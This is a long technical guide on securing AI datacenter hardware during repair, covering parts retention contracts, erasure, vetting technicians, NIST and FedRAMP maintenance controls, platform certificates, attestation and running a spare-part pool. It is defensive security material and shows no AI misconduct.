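Operators can repair equipment on site without an outsider by having their own employees swap the parts. The server maker HPE supports this through its Parts Exchange Service, which is open to customers whose staff meet HPE's training and certification requirements. On NVIDIA's own racks, customers can do this only for a few parts.

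The US standards institute NIST is warier of on-site work. Its catalog of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), includes a control, MA-7, for restricting or prohibiting field repairs, because they may be done with less rigor and fewer quality checks than depot repairs. This concern is mainly about workmanship, and a good escort partly addresses it. FedRAMP, the US government's program for certifying cloud services, does not include MA-7 at any security level, according to its *Maintenance (MA)*.

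The choice between depot repair and exchange depends on whether the operator is more worried about a workshop knowing whose machine it has or about receiving a replacement with no baseline. A developer that expects a state to target it is probably better off with an exchange, because depot repairs would make much of the baseline less useful for comparison anyway. An operator with good records and no particular reason to expect targeting can accept depot repair.

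### Contracts for keeping the failed part

In an exchange, the old part normally becomes the vendor's property, and a customer who keeps it must pay. HPE's service for companies that build its servers into their own products allows 30 days for the return, compared with NVIDIA's ten. HPE also charges the list price if the old part arrives physically damaged or degaussed (wiped with a strong magnet), so a customer who destroys the part to destroy its data pays as much as one who keeps it.

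Retention contracts remove this charge for certain parts. HPE (2016) lists memory, I/O and network cards, controllers, CPUs, system boards, and network devices such as switches and routers. GPUs are not on the list, but it is ten years old, so a buyer should ask for the current one. Dell (2024) offers a similar service that covers repeated failures of drives, motherboards, memory, power supplies and other parts.

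GPUs are harder to keep. Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023) excludes GPUs and GPU baseboards for PowerEdge servers. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) lets US federal customers pay extra to keep theirs. Each server needs its own contract, and each contract covers one repair. A customer can keep at most 5% of all the GPUs it has under such contracts and must return any further defective GPUs to Dell.

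An operator would reach the 5% limit in about 13 months at the planning rate of 4.5% of GPUs a year, but in more than six years at the rate recorded for H100s on the Delta supercomputer. The limit of one repair per server could matter sooner, because at the planning rate about 29% of eight-GPU servers would need a second GPU replaced within three years. Dell's terms have no rule for baseboards that come with eight GPUs attached, so a buyer of such servers should ask how Dell would count each baseboard.

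Customers can easily lose the protection of these contracts by accident. Before a part is replaced, HPE customers must tell the support agent that they want to keep it. If a Dell customer sends in a GPU it was entitled to keep, perhaps because a shipping clerk followed the normal returns procedure, ownership passes to Dell, which then has no duty to return the GPU or erase anything on it. Both vendors may also cancel the contract if a customer's replacements run well above the standard failure rate.

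Keeping failed parts makes most sense for drives and for boards or network cards with built-in storage. A GPU's HBM memory usually loses its contents within minutes of losing power, so a GPU that has sat on a shelf for a day holds little of the model. Some GPUs are still worth keeping because a suspicious failure can only be investigated by someone who has the part. Kept parts need a locked store and a disposal record, since HPE requires customers to destroy them or make sure nobody uses them again, and a hurried employee might take a spare from a forgotten shelf of failed GPUs.

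A customer who pays to keep the old part protects the data on it but still has to check the replacement as thoroughly as any other part. The replacement comes from the same vendor stock whether or not the customer keeps the old part, and under HPE's terms it may be either new or "functionally equivalent to new in performance".

### Before the unit leaves

Staff should first confirm the fault, because many GPU errors don't require replacing the part. They should save the logs, then reset the part, reseat it and, if possible, try it in another machine to see whether the fault recurs there. They should record this work too, because it involves opening a server. The vendor will want diagnostic logs, which often contain machine names, network addresses and user names. Staff can remove most of these before sending the files. NIST suggests not telling suppliers what a system is for and using intermediaries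 to hide the end user's identity, although a serial number registered to the customer makes this less effective.

Staff should next update the baseline record. The unit may have had firmware updates or repairs since acceptance, and any unrecorded change will look suspicious when the unit comes back. Staff should read out the identities and firmware versions again, take new photographs and weigh the unit in exactly the state in which it will travel. If someone removes the drives after the weighing, the recorded weight will be wrong. If the firmware versions can't be read from a dead unit, staff should use the last reading from when it worked and record the date of that reading.

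The operator then erases the storage. Removing the drives is easy, but other components also store data. The BMC stores accounts, certificates and logs in its own memory, the Trusted Platform Module holds keys, and some network cards run their own operating system from built-in storage. A switch holds its configuration, which can include passwords and a fairly complete description of the surrounding network. The baseline should list every place where the unit stores data, so that staff can work from a checklist rather than from memory.

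The next step is to revoke the machine's credentials, which should not wait for the erasure to succeed. The operator can do this entirely from its own side, even if the unit is dead. It cancels the machine's certificates and access tokens, changes its BMC password and any keys it shared with other equipment, and removes it from the list of machines that may receive secrets. The machine should stay off that list until it has passed its checks, or it may rejoin the cluster automatically when someone plugs it back in. Shared passwords make this step much more work, because if 12,500 servers have the same BMC password, sending one away means changing it on all the others.

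After that, staff seal the unit, photograph it with the seal numbers visible, and pack it. Like Lenovo's tamper label, the seals cover only the outward journey, and they are useful only if someone at the depot looks at them. The operator should ask the depot to photograph the seals on arrival, apply its own numbered seals before the return journey, and send those numbers separately from the box. Some vendors will refuse, in which case the outgoing seals do little more than deter a casual thief.

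The operator logs each hand-over with the time, place, seal numbers and names of both people. This includes the hand-over from the data hall to the loading dock, where a pallet may otherwise stand for a day with nobody responsible for it. Staff should check the driver against the booking, since cargo thieves already use hacked accounts. HPE will send a courier for a fee, which shortens the wait, but under its standard terms customers bear the risk of loss on the way back to HPE.

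### Units too broken to erase

A server that needs repair may not start, so it may be unable to run an erasure tool. The operator still has several options, some of which need more advance preparation than others.

The simplest control before sending hardware out is to remove its storage. This works for drives and some plug-in cards, but not for memory chips soldered to the mainboard. If the operator encrypted the data from the beginning and keeps the key elsewhere, it can destroy the key to make the data unreadable. But if a drive unlocks itself with a key from the same server's Trusted Platform Module, its data is unprotected when both go to the depot together. Some boards can run the BMC on standby power when the main processors are dead, which may be enough to clear its accounts and logs.

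If none of this works, the operator can keep the part under a retention contract, or pay for it and destroy it. Destroying a solid-state drive or firmware chip means shredding the chips themselves, because they don't store data magnetically and magnets can't erase them. Otherwise, the operator can revoke every credential the unit held and send it with the data still on it. That may be acceptable for old passwords and logs, but not for model weights, which nobody can revoke.

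FedRAMP's text of NIST's control MA-5(1) requires organizations to develop "alternate controls" for components they can't sanitize, remove or disconnect, but lets them decide what those controls are. It is better to decide before the first failure, and to list which parts may leave unerased and who may approve it, because most people will ship the hardware anyway if they have to decide while a carrier is waiting.

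### While a technician is in the building

When the vendor announces a technician, the operator should call back on a number from the contract (not one from the email or the visitor's badge) and confirm the person's name and employer, the work order and the machine's serial number. Shops also have to guard against impostors, because criminals can pose as repair staff and swap card terminals for rigged ones. The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires merchants to train staff to verify anyone claiming to be a repair technician before giving them access to a terminal. The training must also cover procedures to stop anyone installing, replacing or returning a terminal without verification. Cashiers have to be able to follow these rules, so the rules focus on who gets access and don't require anyone to judge the repair.

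The employer's name matters because the vendor may send another company's staff. Dell's GPU terms, for example, allow it to assign the service to third-party providers. NIST's control MA-5 calls for a list of authorized maintenance organizations or people. NIST suggests issuing temporary credentials, valid once or for a very short time, to people who are not on the list and arrive at short notice. An operator can also require in the contract that the vendor name its subcontractors in advance.

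Once a technician is on site, most of the protection comes from the escort, and governments differ on what they require of escorts. NIST requires them to be technically competent and authorized to be there. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, GCSB, sets the rules for that country's government equipment. Its *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025) requires a technician without a security clearance to have an escort who is cleared and briefed, protects the integrity of the equipment, and "has the authority to direct the technician". It only recommends that the escort know the product well enough to understand the work, and that there be enough escorts to oversee everything that happens.

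Each set of rules covers a gap in the other, because an escort needs both the knowledge to notice a problem, such as a technician plugging in an unknown device, and the authority to object. For AI hardware, knowledge is probably scarcer, since a security guard can't tell a normal GPU exchange from an unusual one. The operator should send someone who has done the same repair or has at least read the vendor's procedure that morning.

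The vendor's contract may undermine the escort's authority. Dell's customers agree to follow its on-site technicians' instructions, and Dell may cancel the service if a customer refuses to cooperate with a technician. An escort who stops the work could therefore put the customer in breach of contract. Operators should agree with the vendor on a clause that lets the escort pause any work without penalty.

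The technician should have access only to the machine named in the work order. This means locking the other racks, providing a network port that reaches only that machine's BMC, and removing the drives beforehand. In a rack such as the NVL72, the neighboring trays are within arm's reach and not locked off, so the escort has to watch the technician's hands. GCSB says agencies should treat equipment sent away for repair according to the most sensitive information in the area it will return to, because an altered machine can endanger better-protected ones nearby. The same reasoning applies to a management switch in a hall of servers that hold weights.

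Technicians normally bring their own tools, including laptops and USB keys. NIST warns that maintenance tools can carry malicious code into a facility, intentionally or not, and its control MA-3 includes inspecting the tools and checking diagnostic media before use. It is safer for the operator to supply the laptop and media than to inspect the technician's, because a short scan will miss anything well hidden. Some vendor diagnostics may run only on the vendor's equipment. In that case, the operator can either ask for the software in advance, check its signature and install it on a freshly wiped laptop, or accept the vendor's laptop and treat the serviced machine as having had an unknown device attached.

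Maintenance tools can also carry the organization's information out of the building. NIST gives the organization four options for equipment that contains such information: verify that nothing is left on it before it leaves, erase or destroy it, keep it in the building, or get an explicit exemption to remove it. Keeping the equipment is the cheapest option for USB keys.

Staff should also count parts in and out by serial number. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* reports that an insider allegedly took processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security PCs and replaced them with inferior parts, causing an estimated $105,800 in damage. A simple count would not have revealed the swap because every slot was still filled. That case was about money and involved an employee, but a simple count would also fail to reveal a technician replacing a network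 card with a modified one of the same model.

The last precaution is video, which NIST's maintenance controls don't require. A camera above the open machine records details that an escort may miss or forget, unless the technician blocks the view. The operator should keep the recording for many months, because an implant can stay silent for that long, as the NSA's did in Syria.

### Remote diagnostics

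A vendor engineer logged in from another country can change firmware and settings as easily as one at the rack, and leaves no physical evidence. Remote sessions should therefore follow the same procedure as site visits. The operator confirms the engineer's identity and the case number through a separate channel, opens the connection itself, limits it to one machine, has a competent employee watch the session live, and records it.

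NIST control MA-4 requires the organization to approve and monitor remote maintenance, use strong authentication, keep records, and end the session and its network connections when the work is done. An optional addition to the control requires the engineer's own computer to be about as secure as the machine under repair. Otherwise, the organization must remove the component from the system and erase the organization's information from it before the service, then inspect it for malicious software before reconnecting it. FedRAMP requires this addition only at its highest level, although an infected computer at the vendor could reach many customers at once.

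During telephone support, an engineer may dictate commands to the operator's employee, who types them with full administrator rights. There is no outside login to record, so the employee should write down each command and refuse to run any whose purpose the engineer can't explain.

### What NIST and FedRAMP require

US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalog, and other organizations use it voluntarily or because a contract requires it. FedRAMP applies selected controls from the catalog to cloud services that agencies use. Its three main classes, B, C and D, have replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

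| Control | What the operator has to do | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Approve and record all maintenance; approve each removal from the site; erase media first; check afterwards that security controls still work | B, C, D |
| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve, control and monitor tools | C, D |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve, monitor, record and close remote sessions | B, C, D |
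| MA-5, maintenance personnel | List authorized people or organizations; supervise everyone else competently | B, C, D |
| MA-6, timely maintenance | Get support or spare parts within a set time after a failure | C, D |
| SR-11(2), parts in repair | Keep configuration control over parts awaiting repair and repaired parts awaiting return | B, C, D |

According to NIST's discussion of MA-2, a useful maintenance record includes the date and time, a description of the work, the names of the people who did it, the name of the escort, and the parts removed or replaced. MA-6 sets a deadline for getting a machine running again, which conflicts with the other maintenance controls because it gives staff a reason to skip checks. An operator with its own stock of accepted spares can meet the deadline without rushing.

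The controls are looser than they appear because many have blanks for the organization to fill in. Class C services, for example, must provide qualified escorts for technicians without the necessary authorization, but FedRAMP requires only Class D services to clear the machine's memory and disconnect its storage beforehand.

SR-11(2) is the control closest to the subject of returned hardware, and it is one sentence long. Most of NIST's controls come with a discussion of how to apply them, but the discussion for this one is "None". The sentence covers parts before and after repair, while MA-2 covers the repair itself. Since NIST lists configuration change control as a related control, a reasonable reading is that each part waiting on a shelf should have a record of its location, who is responsible for it and its intended configuration, and that nobody should change or install it without approval.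 An assessor can test this in an afternoon by picking ten parts from the repair cage and looking for their records, then picking ten records and looking for the parts.

FedRAMP used to apply this control to "all" components, according to the older text preserved in Cloudaware's *SR-11(2) Configuration Control for Component Service and Repair (L)(M)(H)*. In June 2026 FedRAMP announced that it was removing most such preset values, and its *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* now leaves the choice of components to the provider. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that providers treat a required minimum as a maximum. If the rule calls for a check every 30 days, they check every 30 days, even if they could do it daily.

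That argument makes sense for time limits but not for SR-11(2), where the fixed value was already all components, so removing it only lets a provider choose the same coverage or less. Reviewers at FedRAMP and the agencies will still see the choice and can object to it. FedRAMP also kept a separate instruction that providers must document custody, "including replacement devices", before equipment enters the certified system. FedRAMP says the new rules have been optional since July 4, 2026 and become mandatory on January 1, 2027, and that existing services switch at their first independent assessment after that date. A customer who wants to know what a provider does with repaired GPUs should therefore ask which components it has named under SR-11(2).

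### How the controls fail

Most failures of these procedures are ordinary, and each leaves different evidence. The examples below are inferences from how the procedures work, because operators rarely publish their lapses.

| Control | Typical failure | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Staff wipe the drives and forget the storage on a network card | Fewer erasure records than storage devices in the baseline |
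| Credential revocation | Someone revokes the certificate but leaves a shared password in use | None, until someone logs in with the old password |
| Retention of the old part | A clerk ships a part the operator meant to keep | A carrier receipt with a serial number from the retention list |
| Checking the technician | The vendor sends a subcontractor nobody vetted | A different name or employer on the badge log and the work order, if staff recorded both |
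| Escort | The escort can't judge the work, or leaves to take a call | A complete, signed form; only the video shows the gap |
| Operator's own tools | The diagnostics won't run, so the technician uses a personal laptop | A connection in the server's logs from an unknown device |
| Counting parts | Staff count the parts without reading the serial numbers | An unexplained serial number at the next inventory |
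| Remote session | Nobody closes the connection after the repair | A session record with no end time |

The most troublesome failure is an escort who doesn't follow the technician's work, because the paperwork doesn't reveal it. A reviewer can test for this by asking the escort a day later, without showing them the form, which parts the technician touched and in what order. An escort who followed the work can answer roughly. If the answer doesn't match the video, the operator should treat the visit as unsupervised.

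Emergencies suspend several controls at once. A failed switch may stop a training run on thousands of GPUs, and the night shift will let in whoever can fix it. Forbidding exceptions is unlikely to work, because people will make them anyway and then hide them. It is better to allow an exception if someone records it at the time and staff treat the machine as having been outside the operator's control until they have checked it. The usual sign of a hidden exception is an approval dated after the technician's badge opened the door.

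## Establishing which unit came back, and keeping a spare-part pool

When a unit comes back, staff first need to establish which unit it is. Every later check compares the hardware with a record, and the result means little if the record belongs to a different unit. A clean firmware report might describe the server in the next bay, and a different board of the same model can match the original board's photographs. The unit's identity also determines whether staff should compare it with the operator's own baseline or the vendor's.

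Most mismatches will probably be mistakes, since a depot repairs many identical trays and can mix up two customers' trays. An operator that notices at the loading dock can send the wrong tray back, rather than finding out a week later that it has been running another company's hardware next to its model weights.

### Labels, serial numbers and keys

| Evidence | How staff read it | What it takes to copy |
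|---|---|---|
| Printed label | By eye or with a barcode scanner | A printer, or some heat to move the original sticker |
| Serial number stored in the unit | With a management tool | An administrator login and the vendor's service instructions |
| Certificate alone | With software that reads a signed file | Copying the file |
| Certificate with a private key held in a chip | With software that sends the chip a random number and checks its signature | Extracting the key, moving the chip, or relaying the random number to the real chip elsewhere |

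A US criminal case shows that a label may be poor evidence of which unit is present. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges against three men accused of conspiring to divert AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that one co-founded Supermicro, another was a sales manager in its Taiwan office and the third was a contractor. The official buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), the defendants allegedly filled its warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone.

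Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed the contractor and another person using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) places this shortly before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Singh and colleagues report that the labels came from the real machines, while the other two accounts don't specify their origin. No court has yet tested these allegations, and they concern smuggling, not repair, but the method would work equally well on a returned unit. An inspector could have exposed a replica by switching it on.

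Serial numbers that software can read are only slightly better evidence, because legitimate repairs routinely rewrite them. HPE's *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile* requires a replacement board in a server managed through OneView to be given the server's old serial number and product ID. Lenovo's *System board replacement* also requires trained technicians to update the serial number after replacing the board. These rules keep the management software working, but they also allow a server to report its old identity from a different board.

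The same applies to the UUID, a long number that management software uses to recognize a machine. Lenovo explains how to copy the old board's UUID to the new one. If the server is dead, staff can get the UUID from Lenovo's support desk by giving the machine type and serial number printed on the server's label.

A certificate is a signed file that links an identity to a public key. Anyone can copy the file, so a device must also prove that it has the matching private key, which stays inside a chip. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is different each time, an earlier answer can't be reused. Extracting the key from a chip designed to protect it usually requires a laboratory and some spare chips to practice on, so most thieves couldn't do it, but a state could.

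A valid signature identifies the chip but not the hardware around it. Someone could move a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to another board, or put an interposer on its connection to the processor, and it would still sign correctly. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, published guidance for data centers on such interposers in November 2026.

Recording more than one identity per server also helps. On some of HPE's Gen12 servers, the BMC sits on a separate module, and technicians must bind it to the main board again after replacing either one, according to BugZero. One of the two can therefore be new while the other still matches the baseline.

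### Checking a platform certificate

A platform certificate is a signed list of the components a machine contained when the list was made. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), better known as NIST SP 1800-34, describes a demonstration that NIST built with Dell, HPE, Intel and other companies. The guide mainly covers new machines, but staff can run the same check on a returned one. On the Dell server, the check worked as follows.

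1. Staff start the server over the network, using a small operating system that contains Dell's checking tool. NIST recommends doing this on a quarantine network.
2. The tool copies the certificate from the BMC, where Dell stored it at the factory.
3. The tool verifies the signature on the certificate, then follows the chain of signatures up to Dell's root certificate.
4. The tool challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the matching private key. A certificate copied from another server fails here.
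5. If any check so far has failed, the tool reports a failure and doesn't compare the components.
6. Otherwise, the tool takes an inventory of the server and reads the identities of the BMC and the TPM. It compares all of this with the certificate and logs what it expected and what it found.
7. If everything matches, staff enter the server in the operator's inventory under a unique identifier.

HPE's tool verified identity keys in the TPM. For Intel's check, staff entered the serial number in a web portal to download the certificate. That works even if someone has erased the certificate from the machine, but the operator then depends on the portal.

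The check provides strong evidence about the BMC and the TPM, because the certificate contains their cryptographic identities. The evidence for most other parts is weaker because the tools compare details such as manufacturer, model and serial number, so a substituted network card programmed with the old card's serial number would match. The server under test also helps compile the inventory, so altered firmware could introduce false details. Drives with their own keys avoid part of this problem. In the demonstration, three Seagate drives each signed a challenge from the server, which let staff trace them to the manufacturer.

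Diamond and colleagues tested the Intel tools with the component record of a different machine and then with the wrong certificate, and both checks failed, as they should. They also changed the virtual hardware of a test machine, and the monitoring system detected the change. These results are good evidence that the tools detect an ordinary mismatch, but not that they detect one someone is trying to hide. The guide states that the project was not a red-team exercise (a test by people acting as attackers). The servers were general-purpose models, so a buyer of AI servers should ask whether the vendor's certificate lists each GPU and network card individually.

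NIST's demonstration used the UUID to link each machine to its inventory record. If a technician copies the UUID to a new board, as Lenovo's procedure requires, the inventory will still show the same machine. An operator who adopts this design should therefore also link each record to the TPM or BMC identity.

### Amending the certificate after a part swap

A legitimate repair makes the certificate wrong. If a technician replaces a network card, the next check reports a mismatch, just as it would if an attacker had swapped the card. Someone therefore has to issue a new certificate or amend the existing one.

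The amendment is called a delta certificate, which the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines as a signed statement of the changes since the previous certificate. For the network card, it would list the old card as removed and the new one as added, and refer to the original certificate. If a failed drive is replaced the following month, a second delta certificate refers to the first. The verifier starts with the manufacturer's list and applies each change in order to work out what the machine should contain now.

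The issuer must verify that the delta describes the changes correctly. The delta may list only changed properties and must keep the machine's original manufacturer, model and expiry date. It can't cover a TPM replacement, because the original certificate is tied to the original TPM, so the machine then needs a new base certificate. Main-board replacements will often require one too, since the new board may come with its own TPM. The requirement also affects NVIDIA's DGX H100, on which customers may replace the TPM themselves.

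The rules on who may sign are loose. The 2020 version allows any authorized entity that modifies the machine, typically a system integrator or reseller, to issue a delta. The Trusted Computing Group, whose current version dates from January 2026, says any entity can issue a platform certificate and the verifier decides which issuers to trust. Diamond and colleagues expected the machine's owner to issue most deltas. An operator can therefore sign its own deltas and set its checking software to accept them.

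The signature on a delta proves only that someone with the operator's signing key approved the change. If the technician who swaps the card can also sign the delta, it adds almost no assurance. The key should belong to someone who didn't do the repair, and that person should compare the new part's identity with the purchase or spare-part record before signing. The work order can include the delta's serial number so that a reviewer can use either record to find the other.

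NSA Cybersecurity's *Profile Matrix*, part of the documentation for a certificate-creation tool, shows that version 1.0 of the standard has only base certificates. Version 1.1 added delta certificates, and the documentation recommends version 2.1 for anything new. Servers with version 1.0 certificates would therefore probably need a new base certificate before the operator could record repairs this way.

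It is unclear how often server vendors update certificates after their own repairs. Diamond and colleagues wrote that Dell's technicians use special tools to create a new list on site, which Dell then signs. But in a reference guide for its server management software, Dell states that the certificate check does not cover "Part Replacement scenarios", and it repeats this in a later guide for the PowerEdge R860. Dell may have offered re-signing only to some customers or only in the NIST project. For an operator, the product manual is the safer guide to what happens after an ordinary repair. Intel's system, by contrast, let the owner upload the new configuration and download a new certificate, which NIST's team tested on laptops.

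Dell's PC version of the service has similar limits. Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* rules out technical support for components added or changed after the machine leaves the factory. Dell's *Guide to Secured Component Verification (On Cloud)* requires customers to report a mismatch within 30 days of receiving the machine. These rules make the service suitable for checking a machine on delivery, but not after a repair three years later.

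If nobody issues an amendment, each repaired machine will fail its certificate check from then on. At the planning rate, about two thirds of eight-GPU servers would have at least one mismatch after three years, assuming the certificate lists the GPUs. Staff will soon learn to ignore the warning. The simplest remedy is for the operator to keep its own signed list of approved changes and have the software check each mismatch against it. Staff then see only the mismatches that no work order explains. Before buying, the operator should also ask the vendor for an example of a certificate the vendor amended after a real field repair.

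### How Google handles a part swap

Google generates a complete new list after each repair instead of amending the old one. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the system as of May 2024. Google's machines often have several roots of trust, for example one for the main processor and another for a plug-in network card. Each root of trust has its own signing key and a certificate that leads back to its manufacturer.

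When someone assembles or repairs a machine, Google's control software creates a hardware model, which is a record of the roots of trust that the machine should contain. The software combines this with the list of programs the machine should run and signs the result, which Google calls a policy. For each root of trust, the policy contains:

- a name and a physical location inside the machine, which automated repair systems use;
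- a globally unique hardware identity and the root certificate needed to verify it;
- the expected firmware version, and the expected fingerprint of each stage of startup.

Google then revokes the old policy. Otherwise, someone could put the old part back and present the old policy with it. Each policy has a unique revocation number, and Google regularly sends the list of revoked numbers to the computers that do the checking. The policy is stored on the machine it describes, so Google's job scheduler does not need to query a central database that might be down. This is safe because any change to the policy would invalidate its signature.

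Before a machine gets work, the verifier fetches the policy and checks its signature and revocation number. It then sends a random number to every root of trust in the machine. The BMC usually relays these messages, but it doesn't have to be trusted because it can't forge the signatures. The verifier checks that each answer comes from the exact part named in the policy and that the firmware matches. Only a machine that passes gets jobs, user data and the short-lived credentials it needs to reach other services.

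At Google, a machine that fails verification gets no customer jobs, and the repair system first tries to reinstall its software automatically, because most failures come from faulty software updates rather than attacks. That makes sense for a fleet of this size, but an operator who copies the design should send hardware identity failures to a person. Reinstalling software can't change the key in a network card, and it may destroy evidence of how the card got there.

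There may also be a short period after a repair when a verifying computer still accepts the old policy, because it uses a local copy of the revocation list that has not yet been updated. This is a minor weakness, since Google can send urgent updates quickly and an attacker would need to have the old part during that period.

The larger assumption is that the person who enters the swap can be trusted. Google's document explains how the software turns a hardware model into a policy, but not who records the new part or who checks the entry. If a technician accidentally enters the wrong serial number, the part won't match the policy and the machine will fail attestation, which wastes some time but does no harm. But if a technician installs a modified card and enters its identity correctly, the software signs a policy that approves the card, and attestation passes unless the modification shows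 up in the firmware measurements.

The design therefore relies on some earlier step to keep unacceptable parts out. Google may well have such a step. Other operators can add one by having the software accept only parts that staff have checked into the spare-part store and issued for that work order. A dishonest technician would then need help from someone in the store, or would have to modify the part on the way to the machine.

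### When the vendor sends a different unit

For an RMA replacement, the most useful document the vendor can provide is a shipping manifest listing every serial number in the box, preferably with a fingerprint of each part's identity certificate. The vendor should send the manifest separately, because if it is in the box, anyone who opens the box can replace both the part and the manifest.

If the part has a key, the operator can then use it to verify the part's identity. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, describes a procedure in which the server identifies the devices present and collects measurements from each. The server traces each device's certificate back to a trusted root and checks the device's signature on the measurements, then accepts the device or selects another response. According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data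 Model (SPDM)*, HPE's BMC uses SPDM, the industry protocol for these checks, on plug-in cards and certain drives.

A certificate that traces back to Nvidia shows that Nvidia made the chip, but any other genuine Nvidia chip with such a certificate would also pass, including a stolen one. The check is much stronger if the operator also compares the chip's individual identity with the manifest, because the part must then be the one the vendor meant to send.

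Some vendors also compare whole systems with their records. In the process described in Supermicro's *System Attestation*, customers use the server's BMC to create a file of its current configuration and upload it to a portal, which compares the components and firmware with their state when the system left Supermicro. The service covers the company's 13th-generation systems and requires a license. Supermicro presents it as a check for the first day of use and does not mention updating its record after a repair. A customer should ask whether the comparison still works after a part swap, and whether a server returned from Supermicro's own depot gets a new record.

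A repair history is harder to get but worth requesting, because NVIDIA's DGX terms allow refurbished replacements. The operator should at least ask for the date of manufacture and whether anyone has used or repaired the part before. A vendor may refuse to share more, since the history could reveal another customer's failures. Even just knowing that a part is refurbished helps staff judge what signs of wear to expect.

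### Revoking the identities of returned parts

When a vendor takes back a GPU and scraps it, the identity key is still in the chip. If someone salvages and sells the GPU, it will pass the certificate check unless the vendor has revoked its certificate and the buyer checks the revocation list. The same is true of GPUs stolen in transit.

Vendors can't revoke the identity of every returned part, because a refurbished GPU needs a valid identity for its next owner. Revocation therefore suits only parts that should never return to service. The 2020 platform-certificate standard gives several reasons for revoking a machine's certificate, such as a compromised signing authority or a replaced TPM. It doesn't list theft or scrapping, although it doesn't exclude other reasons, and it covers whole machines, not individual GPUs. Customers should ask the vendor in writing whether it revokes the identities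 of scrapped and stolen parts, how soon, and where to get the revocation list.

Operators can do some of this themselves. If the cluster accepts only identities on the operator's own list, as in Google's design, a scrapped GPU can't join unless it is on that list. The operator should also keep the identity of every part it sends away. If one comes back months later as a replacement, the operator will know it isn't new and will still have an old baseline for it.

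### What the used Seagate drives revealed

A part can be genuine and still come with a false history. In 2025, buyers in several countries found that hard drives sold as new had already run for years. Almost 200 readers reported such drives to a German technology site, according to heise online's *Hard disk fraud*. Some had bought them from official Seagate dealers.

The sellers had reset the counters in SMART, the standard log in which a drive records its hours of operation. Seagate's server drives also keep a second log, FARM, which the sellers had not reset. It showed an average of about 25,000 hours, or almost three years. heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reported Seagate's confirmation that SMART values can be reset and that the FARM hours were probably correct. Many of the drives may have come from computing farms for the cryptocurrency Chia, but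 this was unconfirmed.

Checking the second log worked only until the sellers learned about it. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* later described drives whose FARM hours also looked new, although the hours for the individual read heads still showed earlier use. Other warning signs were a production date more than six months before delivery and a barcode that did not lead to Seagate's warranty page with the serial number already filled in. None of these signs is conclusive, but a seller has to know about all of them to pass off a used drive as new convincingly.

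Seagate resets both logs on the used drives that it reconditions and sells, according to heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*. A green border on the label marks these drives, so zero hours in both logs is normal for them. Zero hours doesn't prove that a drive without the border is new, and staff need to look at the other signs.

This is strong evidence that used parts can enter official sales channels as new. The sellers wanted money, so it isn't evidence of spying, but an operator can't know who handled a drive during three years with an unknown owner. Operators should read every usage record a part offers, compare the records with each other, and keep the results. A GPU's stored history of memory errors can also reveal past use. A long error history shows that a GPU sold as new isn't new, though an empty history proves little.

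### Running a spare-part pool

With a spare-part pool, the operator can run most of these checks before anything breaks, so a spare that passed them last week can go in immediately.

Staff should check each part when it enters the store and again when someone draws it. On entry, they verify its identity against the vendor's manifest, carry out the firmware and physical checks, create a baseline record, and put the part in a bag or box with a numbered seal. When someone draws the part, staff compare the seal with the record, put the part in a test server, and challenge its key again. They should also check the current revocation list, because the vendor may have added the part since the first check. The second check can be much shorter because the first already covered everything that happened before delivery, leaving only the time in the store.

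The storekeeper alone shouldn't be able to both create new seals and edit the record. Otherwise one person could open a box, change the part, and make the seal and record match again. Checking parts that have no key, such as many fans and power supplies, depends almost entirely on the seal and the baseline.

New and refurbished parts belong on separate shelves with separate records, because staff have to judge them differently. For example, scratches near a connector are normal on a refurbished card but suspicious on a new one. Keeping them apart also lets the operator reserve new parts for its most sensitive machines. Parts that have not yet passed their checks need a third place, preferably behind a different lock.

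Orders should not name the machine that needs the part. In an ordinary RMA, the vendor can link the replacement to the server that failed. With a pool, the failed server gets a part already in stock, and the vendor's replacement is stored for a later failure, so the vendor knows the customer but not which machine will get the part. For the same reason, a unit that comes back from depot repair can go into the pool with its baseline instead of returning directly to its old position.

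All this requires a fairly large pool of spares. At 12 replacements a day, the planning figure for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 40 spare GPUs would last a little over three days. If the entry checks take two days, about 24 more GPUs will be in testing at any time. An operator that replaces whole four-GPU trays needs as many spare trays as it would individual GPUs, which ties up far more money.

### Assigning spares at random

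Most spare-part stores issue the oldest part first, or the one nearest the door. An attacker who knows this habit can predict which part will go out next. Picking parts at random prevents this.

Suppose the pool holds 40 interchangeable GPUs and an attacker has altered one of them. The attacker knows that a particular server will get a replacement GPU today. If the storekeeper always issues the oldest part and the altered GPU is the oldest, that server will certainly get it. If the operator chooses at random, the chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

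Altering more parts improves the attacker's odds but also makes discovery more likely. The table below assumes that the operator picks four of the 40 GPUs at random and examines them thoroughly enough to notice any alteration.

| Altered GPUs in the pool of 40 | Chance that the failed server gets one | Chance that examining four finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 36% |
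| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |

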